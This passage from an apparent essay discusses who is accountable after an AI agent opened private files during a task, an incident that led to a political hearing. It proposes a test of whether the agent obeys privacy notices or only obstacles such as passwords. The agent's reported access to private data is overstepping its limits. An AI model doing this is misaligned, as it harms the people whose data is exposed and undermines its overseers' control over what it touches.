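A language-model agent could have given the hearing a written explanation, and probably a well-worded apology. Neither would have meant much without evidence that the explanation was true and that the apology would affect what the agent did next. The company can say what it trained the agent to do and what access it allowed. It can also promise to change both, and the politicians can call it back to testify if it doesn't.

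None of this depends on whether the agent was to blame. Judging that would require finding out what information the agent had. If nothing indicated that the files were private, it should be excused, as a clerk would be. If something did, the next step would be to repeat the task with the same obstacles and rewards, changing only the reason for leaving the files alone. An agent that stopped at every password but ignored every privacy notice would be responding to obstacles rather than reasons, like the dog that steals only when its master is out.

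The company would be accountable in either case, much as an owner is accountable for leaving chops within a dog's reach. The task in which the agent opened the files had presumably ended months before October. Another copy of the same model would have information about it only if someone had trained that copy on an account of what happened or put one in its prompt.
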